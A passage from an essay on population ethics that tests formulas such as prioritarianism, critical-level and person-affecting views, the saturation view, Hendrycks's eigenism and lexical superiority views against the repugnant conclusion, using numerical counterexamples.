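In general, T good years divided equally among k lives score √(kT), which grows without limit as the lives get shorter. A population can even score higher with less total welfare if it has more lives. Nine lives of one good year each score 9, while one life of 80 good years scores about 8.9, so the nine lives rank higher despite having 71 fewer good years in total.

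The philosopher Ingmar Persson named the general problem the desirability of welfare diffusion. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, illustrates it with two comparisons. Francis measures welfare in years of good life, so a person at 49 could be someone who lives well and dies at 49. It is plausible that ten people at 49 are better than five at 100 and five at zero, but much less plausible that they are better than five at 100 and nobody else. If we add up the square root of each person's welfare, the ten score 70 and the alternative scores 50 in both comparisons, because a person at zero adds nothing, like someone who never lives.

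The repair also makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. To outrank 10 billion people at welfare 100, the total view requires more than 1,000 billion people at welfare 1, but the square-root formula requires only slightly more than 100 billion. Because the square root is so steep near zero, even a single unit of welfare could outrank those 10 billion lives if more than 10^22 people shared it equally. A curve that is less steep near zero reduces this effect. If g(w) is the natural logarithm of 1 + w, a life at 100 scores about 4.6 and a life very close to zero scores almost exactly its welfare. A large enough population of lives near zero could then outrank the 10 billion with a total welfare of just over 46 billion, compared with their 1,000 billion.

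Prioritarians can reply that their view compares only outcomes in which the same people exist. Parfit took this position. Francis agrees that such a view does not directly imply that welfare diffusion is desirable, but he argues that prioritarians are committed to it anyway. Priority for the worse-off implies that two people at welfare levels 50 and 49 are better than two at 100 and 1. Someone who rejects welfare diffusion holds that one person alone at 100 is at least as good as the two at 50 and 49. It follows that one person alone at 100 is better than the same person with a companion at 1, even though the companion has a life worth living and takes nothing from anyone.

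Prioritarians, like critical-level utilitarians, can't object that the companion makes the population unequal, because they care only about how well off people are in absolute terms. Francis concludes that they must accept welfare diffusion, abandon their view, or take a radical step such as denying transitivity.

Prioritarians disagree about how much this matters. Holtug once thought the total view more plausible than prioritarianism in population ethics, but later called this a mistake. Brown (2007) argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest prioritarian formula is untenable when populations vary, and proposes revised ones.

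One obvious revision is to subtract a critical level. If a life must exceed 5 to improve the world, it scores √w − √5. The eighty lives of 1 now score about −99, and the life of 80 scores 6.7. But four lives of 20 score 8.9, more than any other equal division of the 80 years. With square roots and a fixed total, the best length is always four times the critical level, so the revised formula still favours dividing long lives, but into fewer parts than before.

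### A charge for every life

Subtracting a fixed amount for each life, without the square root, has the opposite bias and favors fewer, longer lives. If we subtract 20 points per life, one life of 100 scores 80 and two lives of 50 score 60 together. This is critical-level utilitarianism again, and Broome thinks it explains why a couple should extend their existing child's life instead of having another child. In Arrhenius's case, the five billion long lives score 900 billion and the ten billion shorter ones score 800 billion.

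Arrhenius argues that the formula gives this result for the wrong reason. It ranks an outcome higher when a fixed amount of welfare goes to fewer people, whether or not those people live longer. The ranking would be the same if the five billion people lived for only 100 years and enjoyed each year twice as much. It would also be the same if the two outcomes contained entirely different people, so that nobody lost anything by having the shorter life.

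He thinks most people care instead about not making anyone worse off when nobody benefits. To separate the two ideas, he changes the couple's choice. They can either extend their existing child's life and have another child whose life is short, or leave the existing child's life short and have a different child whose life is long. The formula ranks these options equally, because each contains one long life and one short one. He suspects most people would extend the existing child's life.

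The charge can also make the formula rank more suffering above less. One life at −110 scores −130, while two lives at −50 each score −140 in total. The single life ranks higher, even though it is more than twice as bad as either of the other two and total suffering is greater (110 rather than 100).

Finally, a small charge doesn't protect the existing child. Suppose she will enjoy 80 very good years if her parents have no more children. If they have another, she will enjoy only 41 such years and the new child 80. Even with a charge of 40 per child, having the second child scores higher, 41 to 40. A charge above 41 reverses the ranking, but then a life of 40 very good years makes the world worse, and a large enough population of such lives ranks below any population in torment. Arrhenius regards this as a decisive reason to reject the formula.

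### Three penalties for death

Perhaps the penalty should apply to deaths instead of lives. Three versions of this idea are worth testing. The test cases are original unless a source is named.

A fixed penalty of 20 for each death subtracts 20 from every life, exactly as before, because every life ends. Killing someone brings her penalty forward but doesn't add another, since she would have died eventually. Only the extra penalty for her replacement's death protects the woman of 40, and it fails to do so if the newcomer will enjoy more than 60 good years, because that gain exceeds the 40 years the woman loses plus the penalty of 20.

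A larger penalty would protect her better, but it would also count against more births. The penalty would have to be at least as large as the newcomer's lifetime welfare to block the exchange no matter how little time she had left. Then the newcomer's birth could never improve the world, even if nobody died to make room.

A planner can avoid a penalty for premature death by creating people with short natural lifespans. Suppose each person scores one point for every year they live and loses one for every year they fall short of their natural lifespan. Someone with a natural lifespan of 80 who dies at 50 scores 20, but someone with a natural lifespan of 50 who dies at the same age scores 50. Eight people who live out natural lifespans of 50 score 400 in total. Five people with natural lifespans of 80 also score 400 if they all reach that age, but only 398 if one of them dies at 79.

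In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) describes a similar way around objections to killing. He first considers farmers who give animals good lives, kill them painlessly and replace them with equally contented ones. He rejects this practice because an animal's interest in several more years of life outweighs the slight extra pleasure that twenty people get from a meal. Farmers can't defend the killing by saying they created the animal, since the same defence would allow parents to kill their children. He then imagines farmers breeding animals that are genetically programmed to die when their meat tastes best. Nobody would kill these animals, and none would live a shorter life than it could have lived.

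McMahan finds it hard to say what would be wrong with that, but he thinks a parallel practice with people would be wrong. He imagines people programmed to die at fifty, leaving healthy organs that could save others. Their lives would be well worth living, creating them would probably violate no right, and they could be free to refuse to donate. One possible objection is that we could have created other people who would have lived longer. A penalty that compares each person's age at death with their own natural lifespan does not account for this.

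Such a penalty can also rank a longer life below a shorter one. Suppose a therapy doubles a woman's natural span from 80 to 160 years, and she dies in an accident at 110. Without the therapy she would have lived to 80 and scored 80. With it, she lives 30 more good years but dies 50 years early, so she scores 60.

Using the same standard span for everyone solves both problems. If the standard is 80, anyone who dies at 50 scores 20, whatever their genes, and nobody loses points by living longer. But someone who dies at 30 after a happy life scores −20. For lives with fewer than 80 good years, the formula is 2w − 80, which counts every life with fewer than 40 good years as a loss. It therefore implies the same kind of sadistic conclusion as a high critical level.

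The last penalty is for frustrating someone's wish to go on living. People who never exist have no such wish, so failing to create them incurs no penalty. Suppose the penalty is 50 points. Killing the woman of 40 and creating someone who will enjoy 80 good years then lowers the score by 10, provided the newcomer's own death doesn't frustrate a wish to go on living.

This penalty rewards creating beings who are easily satisfied and don't mind being killed. A planner who fills the world with them can kill and replace them as often as he likes without incurring the penalty. He also has a reason to discourage ambition, because a person who dies at 80 with plans for another decade scores 30, while an equally happy person who has lost interest in the future scores 80.

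A defender can concede this and point out that the total and average views also reward creating whatever beings score highest, even if they are nothing like us. But those views reward such beings for having more welfare, while the penalty favours people who care less about losing their lives, even when they have no more welfare than anyone else. The formula could also count complex, human-like minds as valuable in themselves, but it would then no longer depend only on how good lives are for the people who live them.

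A wish to live may also be the wrong thing to measure. In an example from Bramble's *Whole-Life Welfarism* (2014), Luna dies before she would have developed a deep love of poetry. Her death seems bad partly because it deprives her of that love, even though she never had a desire for poetry that her death could frustrate.

### Comparing people with how they could have fared

Comparativism drops the special penalty for death and counts every way people could have been better off. Arrhenius defines it as the view that an outcome's value depends on its total welfare and on the comparative harm in it. A person suffers comparative harm in an outcome if she would have been better off in another available outcome. Never existing is not a comparative harm, because the comparison requires the person to exist in both outcomes.

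Suppose each unit of harm subtracts one point. In Arrhenius's first case, both outcomes contain 1,000 billion units of welfare. When the first five billion people live for only 100 years, they lose 100 units each, so that outcome's score falls to 500 billion. In the other outcome, the people who never exist lose nothing, so the score stays at 1,000 billion. Comparativism therefore ranks the long lives higher, for the reason most people would give. It also ranks extending the existing child's life higher in the second version of the couple's choice, where critical-level utilitarianism ranked the options equally.

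If we compare outcomes only two at a time, however, the rankings can go in a circle. Arrhenius imagines three groups of people and three outcomes, each containing two of the groups. In each outcome, one group has a welfare of 10 and the other has 5, and the group at 5 would have 10 in the next outcome. The first outcome is then worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. Arrhenius avoids this by comparing everyone's welfare with the best they could have had in any available outcome. Each outcome then scores 10, which is its total welfare of 15 minus the 5 by which one group falls short of its best.

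But now the ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether a third is available. The figures here are illustrative:

| Outcome | Who exists | Score if all three are available | Score without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | – |
| B | The same ten at 80 | 800 − 200 = 600 | 800 |
| C | Ten others at 70 | 700 | 700 |

With A on the list, C ranks above B, although everyone in B is better off than everyone in C. This matters little if we can choose A. But suppose an attempt to bring about A has only a 10% chance of success and will otherwise lead to C. A planner who wanted C could then use the chance of A to make B look worse.

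Arrhenius suggests measuring harm by expected welfare instead. The people in B would have an expected welfare of 10 if A were attempted and a certain 80 in B, so choosing B no longer harms them. This removes the problem of unlikely options. However, it counts not existing as zero welfare, which fits awkwardly with a view on which nobody can be worse off by not existing.

Comparativism can also favour the present generation at the expense of the next. In another of Arrhenius's cases, an energy policy would lengthen the lives of people alive now, but its waste would shorten the lives of future people. Suppose ten present people would live to 100 with the policy and 90 without it. With the policy, ten future people would live to 71, and without it, ten different people would exist and live to 90. The policy lowers total welfare from 1,800 to 1,710 and creates a large inequality. Comparativism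 still favours it, because rejecting it would harm the present people by 100 units, which lowers that outcome's score to 1,700.

Comparativism also doesn't reliably protect existing people. Unlike views on which only existing people matter, it counts newcomers' welfare in full, so enough newcomers can outweigh any harm. Arrhenius compares an outcome with ten people at welfare level 10, which scores 100, to one in which the same ten people and 200 others are all at level 1. The second outcome has 210 units of welfare and 90 units of harm, for a score of 120. Comparativism therefore ranks it as better, even though the existing people lose nine tenths of their welfare.

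Giving harm ten times as much weight only raises the number of newcomers needed to 991. Any finite weight allows the same result with enough people. If harm takes absolute priority, sparing one person an extra pinprick justifies creating a vast future population with barely good lives instead of different people with excellent ones. Arrhenius concludes that comparativism gives only weak support to life extension if harm has little weight, and has unacceptable implications if harm has a lot of weight. He sees no good way to avoid both problems.

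### Welfare that belongs to whole lives

A different reply is that these exploits rely on a mistaken view of welfare, which treats the years of a life as interchangeable. Bramble holds that something is good or bad only if it makes somebody's life as a whole better or worse in some way. This answers an old puzzle about when death harms the person who dies, since she is still alive beforehand and has no welfare afterwards. On Bramble's view, death need not harm her at any particular time, because an early death is bad for her if it makes her whole life worse than it would have been.

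Counting whole lives blocks any exploit that relies on leaving the dead out of the calculation, such as killing someone less happy than average to raise the average among the living. It also gives a reason to doubt that dividing one long life into several shorter ones preserves its value. A life of eighty years may include a career, old friendships and grown-up children, none of which fit into a life of one year.

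This weakens the exploit of the square-root formula without removing it. Suppose a one-year life has a lifetime welfare of only 0.01. Eighty such lives score 8, less than the 8.9 for one life with a welfare of 80, but ninety of them score 9. The exploit depends on scoring whole lives. If we took the square root of each year's welfare separately, and each year had a welfare of 1, one life of eighty years would score 80, the same as eighty lives of one year. The bias towards short lives would disappear, but the formula would again be indifferent between extending a life and replacing it.

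Fleurbaey and Ponthière, in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, find a related difficulty in the idea that a year of life has the same value whoever lives it. Each of the three versions they examine either violates a basic monotonicity condition or makes the distribution of life-years within the population irrelevant. They conclude that we should give up the idea, but say we could still give priority to people with the lowest quality of life when allocating extra years.

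If years don't all count equally, though, replacing people may be better than extending their lives. Bramble favours a version of hedonism on which repeating a pleasure adds nothing to a life. He compares a life to a painting, which doesn't become more colourful when the artist extends it with more of the same colour. Suppose that by the age of 80 a woman has enjoyed every kind of pleasure open to her. Another 80 years of the same pleasures would add nothing to her lifetime welfare, while a new person would enjoy each of them for the first time.

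Theories that value long projects favor longer lives instead. Such a theory might assign a lifetime welfare of 250 to someone who lives for 200 years and 100 to someone who lives for 100 years. The total view would then rank one 200-year life above two 100-year lives, which total 200, but below three, which total 300.

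## Counting only existing people, or discounting similar ones

Unlike comparativism, person-affecting views give no positive weight to creating happy people. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley, 2024) opens with their usual slogan, which comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson: we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Most of these views still count creating a miserable person as bad. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry.

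The simplest version compares two outcomes by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both, with a deduction for any newcomer whose life is bad. Suppose the 10 billion people in A would also exist in Z. Each of them would lose 99 units in the move from A to Z, and the rest of Z's enormous population would add nothing to offset that loss.

### A gain in two steps

As the mere addition argument showed, such comparisons can't be chained, because newcomers start to count once they exist. Here is an illustration with two people:

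| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | – |
| After step one | 100 | 1 |
| After step two | 40 | 70 |

Step one creates the second person and leaves the first at 100, so it is neutral on this view. Both people exist before and after step two, so both count. The first loses 60 units and the second gains 69, so step two is an improvement. But going straight from the start to the final outcome would be worse on this view, because only the first person's loss of 60 would count.

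A defender of the total view would accept this outcome, since 110 is more than 100. It is a problem for the person-affecting view because a planner who follows that view reaches an outcome that is bad by the view's own standard. If these are still only plans and the second person is not yet born, the planner can even return to the original plan. Dropping the second person from the final plan raises the first from 40 back to 100, which counts as a gain of 60. Someone could charge a small fee for each change that counts as a gain, and the planner would pay every fee and end up with the original plan.

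Treating new happy lives as slightly bad instead of neutral hardly helps. The forum post *The standard person-affecting view doesn't solve the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that each addition can come with a small benefit for existing people. Suppose the view deducts 0.1 for every happy newcomer. If creating the second person raises the first to 100.2, step one is a gain of 0.1, and step two is still a gain of 8.8. With larger populations, repeating the two steps leads towards a vast number of lives just above 0.1, instead of just above zero as under the neutral view. A commenter on the post recognises this as the philosopher Michael Huemer's "benign addition" argument.

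The natural defence is to look ahead. A planner who knows that step two will follow can treat step one as a choice of 40 and 70, and refuse it. Another commenter similarly argues that creating people brings obligations towards them, so the effect of step one on the first person should include the welfare lost in meeting those obligations. But if the planner can't foresee the chance to help the second person, they will still end up at 40 and 70.

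### Theories that forbid only harm

Many philosophers avoid the circle by judging all the available options together. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, examines a family of such views, which he calls harm-avoidance theories. They all permit any option that harms nobody. Harm here includes the comparative harm that Arrhenius counts, and also having a bad life when one need not have existed. Campbell considers only how many people exist, who they are and how well they live, so he leaves out factors such as promises and special obligations. He also leaves out choices between creating one happy person and creating a different, happier one.

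Under the simplest of these theories, we should minimise total harm. If all three outcomes in the table above are available, the first is best because it contains only the first person, at 100, and harms nobody. The second outcome leaves the second person 69 units short of her best, and the third leaves the first person 60 short. The theory can still be exploited if step two comes as a surprise, because by then the only choice is between a harm of 69 and a harm of 60.

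Minimising harm also goes wrong when every option is known in advance. Campbell uses a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross:

| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | – | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The theory requires option 1. Under the theory, we must avoid giving Bob a good life merely because it could have been better, even though the only way to make it better is to torment Anne. Campbell calls this the problem of improvable life avoidance. Option 1 is also dominated, since option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Without option 3, option 2 would harm nobody and the theory would require it. A planner who didn't want Bob to exist could therefore rule out option 2 by adding option 3 to the list.

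Campbell discusses two theories that fix both faults. Under Michael McDermott's 2019 theory, a person can object to an option only if an alternative would be better for her and cause less total harm. Option 3 causes more harm than option 2, so Bob cannot object to option 2, and it is permissible. Under Joe Horton's 2021 theory, roughly, the alternative must contain more welfare, and nobody must be able to object to it in turn. This makes option 2 the only permissible choice.

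Both theories fail in another case, where Ella exists whatever we do:

| | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | – |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Here they permit option 1, which leaves Ella in misery when she and Fred could both have had good lives. On McDermott's theory, Ella cannot object by pointing to option 2, because it leaves Fred 999 units short of his best, while option 1 makes her only 10 units worse off. On Horton's theory, nobody can object to option 3, which has the most welfare. Fred can therefore object to option 2 by pointing to option 3, so Ella cannot use option 2 to object to option 1.

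Campbell proves that no harm-avoidance theory can satisfy all of the following principles:

- If one option gives everyone a bad life, and another gives the same people and some newcomers equally good lives, choosing the bad lives is wrong.
- If we needn't choose an option that is worse for someone in a choice between two, adding a third option cannot compel us to choose it, as long as she is the only person the better of the two harms.
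- A permissible option cannot exceed every alternative without limit in both the number of people harmed and the harm to each.
- At least one option is always permissible.

The proof replaces Fred with a very large group of people, each at 1 in option 2 and at some enormous level in option 3. In a straight choice between options 1 and 3, option 1 harms nobody, because Ella is at −9 instead of −10. Option 1 is therefore permissible, and we needn't choose option 3. By the second principle, we still needn't choose option 3 when option 2 is added. Since something must be permissible, either option 1 or option 2 is. But the first principle rules out option 1, and the limit on harm rules out option 2, because so many people would each be so much worse off than in option 3.

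Campbell thinks dropping the limit on harm is the least bad way out. A theory could give people who exist anyway absolute priority over newcomers with good lives, however much happier the newcomers could have been. He tests this on a choice in which Josie can live alone at 100, live at 101 with many others at 1, or live at 99 with the others at 99. Absolute priority requires us to put the others at 1, because either alternative would leave Josie one or two units worse off. Campbell expects even most harm-avoidance theorists to reject this. He also doubts that anyone can save the procreation asymmetry by abandoning the theories. If we needn't create happy people, it's hard to see how we could have a duty to make Ella worse off to create them.

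### Guiding choices without ranking outcomes

Harm-avoidance theories divide acts into permissible and impermissible ones. They needn't rank outcomes, so a defender can say that they have no score for anyone to inflate. A third commenter on the forum post suggests combining concern for the preferences of existing people with a few minimal duties towards possible people: we shouldn't create minds that regret being born, or place new minds in poor conditions when we could easily have provided better ones. This view doesn't specify which population is best, but it could still forbid step one of the exploit, since it would be careless to create someone at 1 who could easily have been at 70.

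This is a good reply to the charge that the view ranks outcomes in a circle. But a series of choices can also get around a rule about what we may do. Thornley's paper concerns person-affecting views of this kind, which say that we may create happy people but don't have to. In one of his cases, we first decide whether to create Amy at welfare 1 and then whether to create Bobby at 100. Some person-affecting views forbid creating Amy alone when we could create Bobby alone instead. Yet when the choices come one after the other, we may create Amy, because her life is good, and then decline to create Bobby, because nobody has to create happy people. We have then created Amy alone, as these views forbid, through two choices that they permit.

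To prevent this, the view could forbid creating Amy, even though her life would be good and Bobby could still be created later. Or it could require creating Bobby if Amy already exists, but that gives up the freedom that made the view attractive. A defender might instead accept the result, arguing that what we may do depends on which options remain, and that once Amy exists, having Bobby without Amy is no longer an option.

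Other person-affecting views permit creating Amy with welfare 1 rather than Bobby with welfare 100. Thornley challenges these views by adding a third option, creating both with welfare 10. If we may still create Amy alone, we may choose an outcome that is worse for her and also leaves out another good life. If we may create both, we may make Bobby 90 units worse off so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Otherwise we must create Bobby alone, which means that adding an option we may not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, though that was permissible before.

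### The case for variety

A different repair counts new people but gives each life less weight the more it resembles others. The inhabitants of Parfit's Z, with their muzak and potatoes, all seem to lead much the same life, which may be part of why Z is so unappealing.

William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, develops this idea in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He compares two worlds of the same size. In one, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member improves it, because some people gain and nobody loses. The improved world has the same number of people at the same welfare level as the world of copies.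 If only welfare levels matter, these two worlds are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

One argument for valuing variety starts from how we would want to spend a single, extremely long life. Most of us would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the best one, even if we could never get bored. MacAskill suggests that an impartial judge should view everyone's lives somewhat as we view the parts of our own. He also compares lives to works of art, since making Michelangelo's original *David* seems more valuable than making its thousandth replica.

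A sceptic can say that variety is useful only because it helps people learn, or because we're unsure which lives are best. Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill, in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, answers that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some of its moments worse than they could have been. The analogy is imperfect because one person enjoys the whole of a varied life, but nobody lives through the whole of a varied world.

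On the Saturation View, each experience contributes its welfare to its own type and to similar types. The value of a type rises with the welfare in it, but more and more slowly, up to a limit. For example, if we ignore the overlap between types and a type with x units of positive welfare has a value of x/(x + 1), then ten units in one type are worth about 0.91, while one unit in each of ten types is worth 5 in total.

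Barely good experiences could be varied too, so to block the repugnant conclusion the view has to assume that they can cover only a small part of the range of types. MacAskill argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, never come in a barely good form. He also appeals to the repugnance of Z itself, which makes it less surprising that the view avoids Z. Because the view counts experiences instead of whole lives, it can still favour a vast population whose lives mix ecstasy with agony and are barely worth living overall.

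Saturation also means that adding more of a common type of suffering barely lowers the score. Suppose negative welfare follows the same curve, and one type of suffering already contains 1,000 units. Adding another 1,000 lowers the score by only about 0.0005. Adding one experience of a new type, with a welfare of 0.001, raises it by about 0.001, so doing both raises the score. MacAskill could avoid this by counting suffering in full, but enough slight suffering would then outweigh any amount of bliss. Setting the limit on badness extremely high would confine the problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies. He considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

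### Counting duplicate minds

A view that discounts similar people needs a rule for exact copies. Suppose a computer runs the same blissful mind twice, identically. There may be two experiences, or one that happens in two places. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the idea that there is only one.

The one-experience answer, combined with the total view, would discourage exact copying. If the mind has a welfare of 100, a million identical copies are together worth only 100. But the rule is easy to get around. As MacAskill points out, changing the shade of a background object makes each copy a new experience with its full value. A million copies that differ only in this way are worth 100 million. The rule also implies that rerunning a tormented mind exactly as before adds nothing bad.

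The Saturation View avoids this trick because it treats near-copies almost the same as perfect copies. A second copy of a blissful mind is worth nearly as much as the first, and the value of further copies falls gradually whether or not someone has changed the background.

### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks discounts shared features for another reason. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, asks what an AI system has reason to care about when people can copy, pause and merge it. His answer is that identity comes in degrees, and so should concern. An agent's pattern consists of the memories, relationships, values and other traits that make it what it is. Other beings carry parts of that pattern, and the agent should value their welfare accordingly:

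S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w is a being's welfare and c is its connectedness to the agent's pattern. The formula gives egoism if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if c is the same for everyone. Hendrycks measures connectedness by how much of the pattern's information a being carries, with a penalty for redundancy that he takes from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing credit among contributors. The simplified formula treats the pattern as a set of independent elements and divides the credit for each element equally among everyone who carries it. If an element makes up 20% of the pattern and four beings carry it, each gets 0.05. A private memory that only a spouse shares therefore counts for much more than a language that millions speak.

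Unlike the other formulas, which are impartial, this one ranks outcomes relative to a particular agent or community. In one set of illustrative estimates, a person's connectedness is 0.577 to themselves, 0.093 to a spouse and less than a trillionth to a foreign stranger. Two agents can therefore rank the same outcomes in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

Hendrycks argues that eigenism blocks the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a community of 1,000 people at welfare 100 carry all of its pattern between them, so the score is 100, and that a fifth of the pattern consists of generic elements that everyone carries, such as basic biology and common knowledge. Now add a million strangers at welfare 1 who share only these generic elements. No number of such strangers can contribute more than 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the score, and they take most of the credit for the generic elements away from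 the original members. The score falls to about 80.2, so the community has reason not to add them.

Hendrycks applies this idea to a proposal to replace a billion flourishing humans with a hundred trillion barely happy AI systems. The idea gives the humans a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that the replacement would be worse from an impartial point of view. A community of those AI systems would judge by its own pattern and could prefer its own survival for the same reason.

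### Removing the less happy carrier

The limit on what strangers can add comes from averaging. If n beings each carry an element, each gets 1/n of the credit, so the element contributes its share of the pattern multiplied by the carriers' average welfare. As an original test, suppose two beings carry the whole pattern, one at welfare 10 and the other at 4. The score is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Removing the less happy one raises the score to 10 although nobody is better off, so the faults of averaging recur within each element of a pattern.

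Hendrycks doesn't discuss this case, but parts of his theory are relevant. He accepts that deleting redundant copies does little harm, because what matters is whether anything unique is lost. Shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would not destroy the play, and he thinks that shutting down 999 identical AI instances is closer to closing browser tabs than to killing people. This explains why removal might be harmless, but not why it should count as a gain.

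Unique memories give some protection. Suppose the two carriers share a fraction s of the pattern, and each alone carries half of the rest. With both alive, the score is still 7. Removing the less happy one destroys its unique part, and the score becomes 5 + 5s. Removal therefore raises the score only if they share more than 40% of the pattern.

In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests giving irreplaceable carriers extra protection by using the logarithm of their welfare, which falls without limit as welfare approaches zero. If death counts as zero welfare, no benefit to others could justify such a carrier's death. This protection wouldn't help a redundant carrier, because the formula leaves its welfare almost unchanged. It also depends on counting the dead at zero instead of leaving them out. When Hendrycks extends the formula to negative welfare, he replaces ln(w) with ln(w + 1), which equals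 zero at death, so the protection is no longer absolute.

His time-extended formula helps more, because it adds up the score over the whole future. Suppose the carrier at 10 will last 20 years, the carrier at 4 will last 40, and they share the entire pattern. Keeping both gives 20 years at 7 and 20 years at 4, for a total of 220. Removing the less happy one gives only 20 years at 10, or 200. The less happy carrier now has value as a backup, but if it would outlive the other by less than 15 years, removing it still raises the score.

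The extended formula can also be gamed when beings can be paused. Only active carriers share the credit, so a planner could pause the less happy one for 20 years and restart it when the other is gone. The score would then be 20 × 10 + 40 × 4 = 360, compared with 220 if both run from the start, though each being has the same total welfare either way. As with Grill's birth cohorts, rescheduling lives raises the score without improving any of them. Hendrycks expects connectedness to fade as information degrades, which would reduce the reward for waiting, but a well-preserved digital copy might lose very little in 20 years.

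## Placing excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones

Superiority views, also called lexical or non-Archimedean views, hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. They change how a formula measures welfare, whereas most of the repairs so far change how it combines different people's welfare.

On the total view, Z outranks A because of a fact about ordinary numbers: if you add any positive number to itself enough times, the result exceeds any other number you care to name. Parfit compared Z to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, replies that welfare isn't like milk, because it has more than one dimension. He records a life's welfare as two numbers, i for important goods and t for trivial ones. He doesn't say which goods are which, but friendship and knowledge might be important and mild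 bodily pleasures trivial. A population's score is then a pair of sums:

V = (i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ, t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

In the simplest version, the population with a larger total of important goods is better, and trivial goods only break ties. Suppose an excellent life scores (100, 0), with important goods listed first, and a life of muzak and potatoes scores (0, 1). Ten billion excellent lives score (1,000 billion, 0). Z's first number is zero no matter how many people it contains, so it always ranks lower.

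Adding a good life always raises this score and adding a bad one always lowers it, so the view avoids the sadistic conclusion and accepts mere addition. It rejects levelling instead. As on the total view, people unaffected by a choice don't change how its outcomes rank.

Many people make similar judgments about a single life. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* uses a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will die at 77, but the oyster can enjoy its mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, yet many of us would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted.

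### Exploits of the two-number score

Ten people who each have 10 units of important goods and 1,000 units of trivial goods score (100, 10,000) in total. If one of them gains a single unit of important goods and all ten lose 2,000 units of trivial goods, the score becomes (101, −10,000), which ranks higher because important goods are compared first. The repugnant conclusion can also return with important goods alone. If these goods can come in small amounts, more than 1,000 billion people at (1, 0) outrank ten billion at (100, 0).

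Nebel suggests that important goods may not come in small amounts. Perhaps a life is either meaningful or not. Or perhaps the important good is a combination of love, understanding, beauty and achievement, and anyone who has all of them already has quite a good life. He accepts that his solution depends on what makes life worth living, and that hedonists who rank no pleasure above any other can't use it.

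Most defenders of superiority want to say only that some large number of excellent lives beats any number of mediocre ones, not that a single excellent life does. But separability rules out this weaker claim unless the stronger one is also true, provided that every pair of populations is comparable and the comparisons can be chained. Suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, we can make the same exchange for a second excellent life, and a third, and so on, until ten million billion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. So either one excellent life beats any number of mediocre lives, or no number of excellent lives does.

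Nebel's solution is to let some populations be incomparable. Suppose a gain of more than 1,000 important units outweighs any loss of trivial goods, while a smaller gain outweighs only a loss of fewer than 1,000 trivial units per important unit gained. Then eleven excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, while one excellent life is better than 99,999 mediocre lives but incomparable with 100,000.

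As with a range of critical levels, a planner can exploit incomparability. Replacing one excellent life with 100,000 mediocre ones doesn't make the population worse, but eleven such replacements do, and ten billion turn A into Z. Nebel discusses a similar pattern in choices between charities and thinks it is familiar from ordinary duties. If you promised two children a cookie each and have already eaten one, eating the other may not be a further wrong. This might excuse the individual steps, but a planner who judges each change separately still reaches Z. In a footnote, Nebel adds that he now seriously doubts whether values can be incomparable.

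### The ladder from excellent to mediocre

Lives can be ranked from excellent to mediocre in small steps, with each level only slightly worse than the one above. If any number of people at one level could be outdone by a larger number at the next level down, a series of such steps would lead from A to Z, and Z would be better. A superiority view must therefore deny this for at least one step. If all populations are comparable, there is a level, say welfare 80, where some number of people are better than any number at 79, even if there are a trillion trillion more people at 79 and each is only one unit worse off.

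In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that these views must either accept that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or leave the ranking of populations radically incomplete. Someone might reasonably find the repugnant conclusion easier to accept than either.

Defenders can reject finite fine-grainedness, the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Extra days of mild pleasure are slight improvements, but they never bring the oyster up to Haydn's level. Giving the oyster autonomy or the capacity for love might, but neither would be a slight improvement. Critics reply that love, knowledge and autonomy all seem to come in degrees.

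Nebel also thinks the ladder argument relies on vagueness. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are bald. Likewise, the boundary between excellent lives and lesser ones may be vague. He points out that the total view has a sharp line too, at zero, though that line at least separates good lives from bad ones.

Pain makes the ladder harder to deny. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, imagines a series of lives that contain nothing but pain, from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable discomfort. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less intense. It seems incredible that at some step no number of the milder lives could be worse than a single one of the harsher lives. But if there is no such step, a view that keeps the superiority of excellent lives faces this argument:

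1. Some number of excellent lives, say ten billion, is better than any number of barely good ones.
2. For any number of barely bad lives, enough barely good lives would outweigh them.
3. So the ten billion excellent lives would outweigh any number of barely bad lives.
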